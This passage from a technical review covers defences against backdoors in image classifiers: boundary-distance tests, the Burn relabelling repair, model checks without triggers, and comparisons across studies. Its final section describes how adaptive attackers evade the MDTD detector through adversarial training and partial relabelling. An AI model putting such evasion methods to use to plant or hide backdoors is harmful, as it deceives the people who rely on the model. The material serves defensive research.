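| Fashion-MNIST (10 labels) | 99.6% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| Traffic signs (43 labels) | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The test still caught at least 95% of triggered images when the patch was 50% to 80% transparent, and at least 98% when the patch was shrunk to four pixels. The experiments didn't include patterns that cover the whole image.

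These results could occur even if triggered samples lie close to the boundary. In a backdoored model, a perturbation that changes most labels may do so by pushing images into the target region. A triggered sample is already in that region, so the same perturbation would keep it there or move it deeper, even if a small step in another direction would cross the boundary.

The false alarms fit this explanation. Clean images of the target label would also keep their label, so the test would flag them. With ten equally common labels, such images make up 10% of clean images, close to the 9.3% and 10.2% in the table. With 43 labels the average share is 2.3%, though some traffic signs are much rarer. Xue and colleagues don't report which clean images their test flagged, so this is a guess. If it is right, the test rejects nearly every genuine image of the target label, which can't be seen from an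 average false-alarm rate.

They also tried perturbations computed separately for each image, which did worse. With DeepFool, the method caught as few as 65% of triggered images and passed as few as 48% of clean ones. They explain that a search tailored to a triggered image attacks the trigger, because the trigger produces the label. This agrees with *Burn*, which found that the shortest way out of the target region usually restores the source label.

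The figure for clean images is odd because DeepFool normally continues until the label changes, so nearly all clean images should have passed. Perhaps a limit on the perturbation's size stopped the search early. A search that always changes the label can't be used to test whether the label stays the same. MDTD can use such searches because it compares the lengths of the perturbations.

### Cleaning a training set

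A defender who has the training data can use boundary distances to remove the backdoor as well as detect it. The method in *Burn*, by Su and colleagues, starts from a backdoored model and its poisoned training set and doesn't need a separate set of clean images.

In the first phase, they compute the boundary distance of every training image and take the 0.5% with the largest distances. They relabel each image with the class the model assigned when the search crossed the boundary, which for a triggered image is usually the source label. Then they fine-tune the model on the relabelled images so that it learns to classify triggered images correctly. They also keep a frozen copy of the original model.

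In the second phase, they score each training image by

$$S(x) = (1-\omega)\,\frac{\ell(x)}{\ell_{\max}} + \omega\,\big(1 - \cos(f_0(x), f_t(x))\big),$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the boundary distance, $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest distance in the training set, and $f_0$ and $f_t$ are the outputs of the frozen model and the current one. The second term is large for images that the repair has affected most, which should be the poisoned ones. Su and colleagues relabel the images with the highest scores, treat those with the lowest scores as clean, and fine-tune on both groups. They repeat this 20 times, while $\omega$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the relabelled share rises from 0.5% to 1%.

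For the BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, this reduced the success rate to 2.5% and left the model 64.4% accurate on clean images. Relabelling up to 2% of the images instead of 1% lowered the success rate to 2.3% and reduced accuracy by another 1.6 points.

In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues corrected the labels of a few poisoned images and fine-tuned the model once. The result suggests that the defender doesn't need to find every poisoned image.

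| Poisoned images corrected | BadNets success rate | Blended success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.7% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 45.9% |
| 20 | 25.5% | 26.3% |
| 30 | 12.3% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 2.3% |

They conclude that about 30 images are enough to neutralize a backdoor completely. This is roughly right for the blended trigger, but the BadNets trigger still worked one time in eight. Correcting 50 images also lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

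The first phase is safe only if poisoned images are common. In these experiments, they made up 10% of the training set, so the 0.5% of images farthest from the boundary could all have been poisoned. If an attacker poisoned only 50 of 50,000 images, the top 0.5% would contain 250 images, and the first phase would give wrong labels to 200 clean ones even if the ranking were perfect. Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack needed an even smaller share. Su and colleagues base their 1% limit on the argument that an attacker needs a certain poisoning rate to succeed. They acknowledge that the method depends on detecting the poisoned images accurately.

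Clean-label attacks break another assumption, that the search restores correct labels. Their poisoned images already have the correct label, so the search replaces it with a wrong one. This may still weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, and Su and colleagues report low success rates for all seven attacks they tested, including a clean-label one.

### Checking a model without a triggered sample

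A user may want to check a downloaded model for a backdoor before any trigger appears. Four methods do this using only clean images. Of the two already discussed, *Model X-ray* (Su and colleagues) uses maps, and *Odyssey* (Edraki and colleagues) searches for a shared direction. The other two are *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) and *Attack To Defend* (Fares and Nandakumar).

| Method | Access to the model | Clean images | What a backdoor should change |
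|---|---|---|---|
| *Model X-ray* | Labels only | 60 | One label surrounds the clean images |
| *Odyssey* | Gradients | 40 per label, plus a set for testing | One direction changes most labels |
| *AEVA* | Labels only | 40 per label | The route to the target uses few pixels |
| *Attack To Defend* | Labels only | A small set | Small adversarial changes do more damage |

Su and colleagues compute two scores from the maps in *Model X-ray*. The area score is the share of a map that has the labels of the three clean images used to draw it. The entropy score measures how evenly the labels divide the map. If label $m$ covers a share $p_m$, the entropy score is

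$$H = \frac{1}{1-10}\log \sum_m p_m^{10}.$$

Low values of either score suggest a backdoor. Raising the shares to the tenth power makes the largest label dominate the sum. An even split among ten labels gives 2.30, and a map with one label covering 85% gives about 0.18. For CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues set the threshold at 0.873. A map falls below that when one label covers more than roughly 46% of it. They average each score over a model's 20 maps, so a check takes 200,000 predictions, which took about half a minute on their hardware for small images.

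They tested 20 clean models and 20 backdoored models for each of seven attacks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

| Dataset | Entropy score: average (worst attack) | Area score: average (worst attack) | Neural Cleanse: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 (0.74) | 0.89 (0.75) | 0.77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.99 (0.94) | 0.98 (0.90) | 0.89 |
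| CIFAR-100 | 0.91 (0.75) | 0.98 (0.90) | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, ten labels | 0.88 (0.73) | 0.94 (0.88) | 0.87 |

The entropy score weakens when several target labels appear on the same map. For a BadNets attack in which each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels had its own target, it fell to 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The area score did better, at 0.75. Both scores also weaken at a poisoning rate of 1%. The exceptions seen in the maps remain, with the entropy score missing the blended trigger and WaNet raising the area score.

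The thresholds differ widely between datasets, from 0.873 for CIFAR-10 to 2.040 for traffic signs, and Su and colleagues estimated them from models they knew to be clean or backdoored. To set a threshold, a user with a single suspect model would first have to train or find comparable models whose status is known.

Edraki and colleagues' test starts with a batch of clean images and finds the shortest step from each image to the decision boundary. It scales these steps to equal length, adds them up and rescales the sum to a fixed length. After repeating this up to ten times, it adds the result to the remaining clean images and flags the model if it mislabels at least half of them.

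The test was 98.7% accurate on the CIFAR-10 models in *Odyssey*. It detected 99.4% of the many-to-many models, even though clean images were on average farther from the boundary in those models than in clean ones. The test therefore seems to depend more on the shared direction than on short distances. On Fashion-MNIST, it classified every clean model correctly but detected only 71% to 82% of backdoored ones, depending on the attack.

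Guo and colleagues look for a different sign, which they call an adversarial peak. For a clean image and a candidate label, they search for a pattern $\mu$ that produces the label while keeping the sum of its absolute values small. The peak is the largest single value in the pattern. If the label is the target of a small patch, most of the pattern should fall on the pixels of that patch, so the peak should be higher. For example, a pattern whose absolute values sum to 10 could change 1,000 values by 0.01 each, or 16 values by about 0.63 each.

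With a single image, the peak in a backdoored network exceeds every peak in a clean network only about 60% of the time, so Guo and colleagues take the highest peak over several images. If the images were independent, using five would raise the 60% to 99%. The researchers then look for a label with an abnormally high peak, using the same median-based test as Neural Cleanse, and report an overall accuracy of at least 86.7%.

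The method assumes that the trigger covers few pixels, which limits the backdoors it can detect. Guo and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a faint trigger over the whole image would place every clean image near the boundary, and that such a model would be impractical because even small random changes could alter its output. But a network can be very sensitive in one direction and stable in nearly all others, as ordinary networks are, and blended backdoors do work in practice.

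Fares and Nandakumar's test relies most directly on claim B. The defender trains a separate reference model on a small clean set and creates adversarial examples strong enough to fool it almost every time. The defender then gives the same examples to the suspect model and computes

$$S = \frac{A_C - A_R}{A_C},$$

where $A_C$ is its accuracy on the clean images and $A_R$ its accuracy on the adversarial ones. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 36%, $S$ is 0.6. If it falls only to 72%, $S$ is 0.2. A value above a chosen threshold marks the model as backdoored. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' detector in *Cassandra*, this requires no large collection of clean and backdoored models.

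Other things can also make a model sensitive, though. Adversarial examples tend to transfer better between similar networks, so a clean model that resembles the reference model may score higher than one that doesn't. The training method also affects sensitivity a lot. If an attack makes the model slightly harder to fool on clean images, as the many-to-many attacks in *Odyssey* did on CIFAR-10, the difference the test relies on could shrink or reverse.

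### Scores from different studies

Most of these scores come from the detectors' own designers, who also chose the attacks and trained the models. Their results for STRIP, a rival detector, show how much the setting matters. STRIP blends an input with clean images and flags it if the predicted label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, Rajabi and colleagues found that STRIP wrongly flagged 26% to 30% of clean images, while Xue and colleagues found that it flagged 10%. On traffic signs, STRIP caught 85% to 100% of triggered images in the first study and 74% in the second, where the trigger was a faint patch that blending easily destroys.

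The results of model checks vary just as much, so the best detector in one comparison could easily be beaten in another. Neural Cleanse had an area under the curve of 0.88 for BadNets models in Su and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. In Edraki and colleagues' experiments, it was only 67% accurate on models where the trigger could appear anywhere in the image.

The NIST contest is a fairer test because the detectors' designers didn't make the models. The accuracy of Edraki and colleagues' detector fell from 98.7% on their own CIFAR-10 models to 85.0%, 83.4% and 73.0% on the first three sets of contest models, and to 61.1% on the fourth, whose models had adversarial training. They point out that the fourth set provided only five images per label for finding the shared direction, and that adversarial training changes the shape of the boundary. Two rival detectors scored 53% and 47% on the same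 set.

### Attackers who know the detector

Rajabi and colleagues also tested MDTD against attackers who know how it works. The first attacker uses adversarial training to move clean inputs away from the boundary, so that triggered inputs no longer stand out. The second gives some triggered training images their correct labels, as in the earlier test of the link between trigger and target. Rajabi and colleagues conclude that both attacks can reduce detection, but only by making the model inaccurate or the backdoor unreliable.

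The results for strong adversarial training support this. On CIFAR-10, MDTD's scores for the six triggers fell to between 0.42 and 0.85, but the models' accuracy on clean images also fell, from about 81% to between 27% and 40%, which a user would notice. On a graph dataset of molecular compounds, accuracy fell to 48% while MDTD still scored 0.89.

Three other results don't fit the conclusion as well:

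| Model and trigger | MDTD score, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blended, weak adversarial training | 0.91 → 0.74 | 81.1% → 80.2% | 99.95% → 99.88% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, half the triggered images labelled correctly | 0.77 → 0.16 | 81.2% → 80.1% | 97.4% → 71.0% |
| Spoken commands, noise replacing part of the clip | 0.80 → 0.69 | 94.4% → 94.7% | 99.95% → 99.75% |

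In the first and third cases, detection got worse with almost no downside for the attacker. The second attack became less reliable, but a trigger that works 71% of the time is still dangerous. If the false-alarm rate stayed near 15%, a score of 0.16 means the filter caught only about 9% of triggered images. Rajabi and colleagues acknowledge the exception for audio, and suggest that the clips vary so much in length and range that small adversarial changes hardly affect accuracy.

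They also argue that a user can restore detection by remeasuring clean distances on the altered model and setting a new threshold. This seems sensible against the first attacker, who moves the clean inputs, but the results they cite come from models whose attackers hadn't adapted. A new threshold would help less against the second attacker, because no cutoff can separate triggered and clean inputs if they lie at similar distances.

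These experiments cover two simple strategies on one image dataset, with a few additional tests on graphs and audio. Neither attacker trained the model directly against the detector's distance estimates, so the results don't show how much a determined attacker would have to give up. The results also don't apply to the model checks, which look for different signs. Other researchers have built attacks specifically to evade detection, and a detector that scores well against standard attacks may still miss these.
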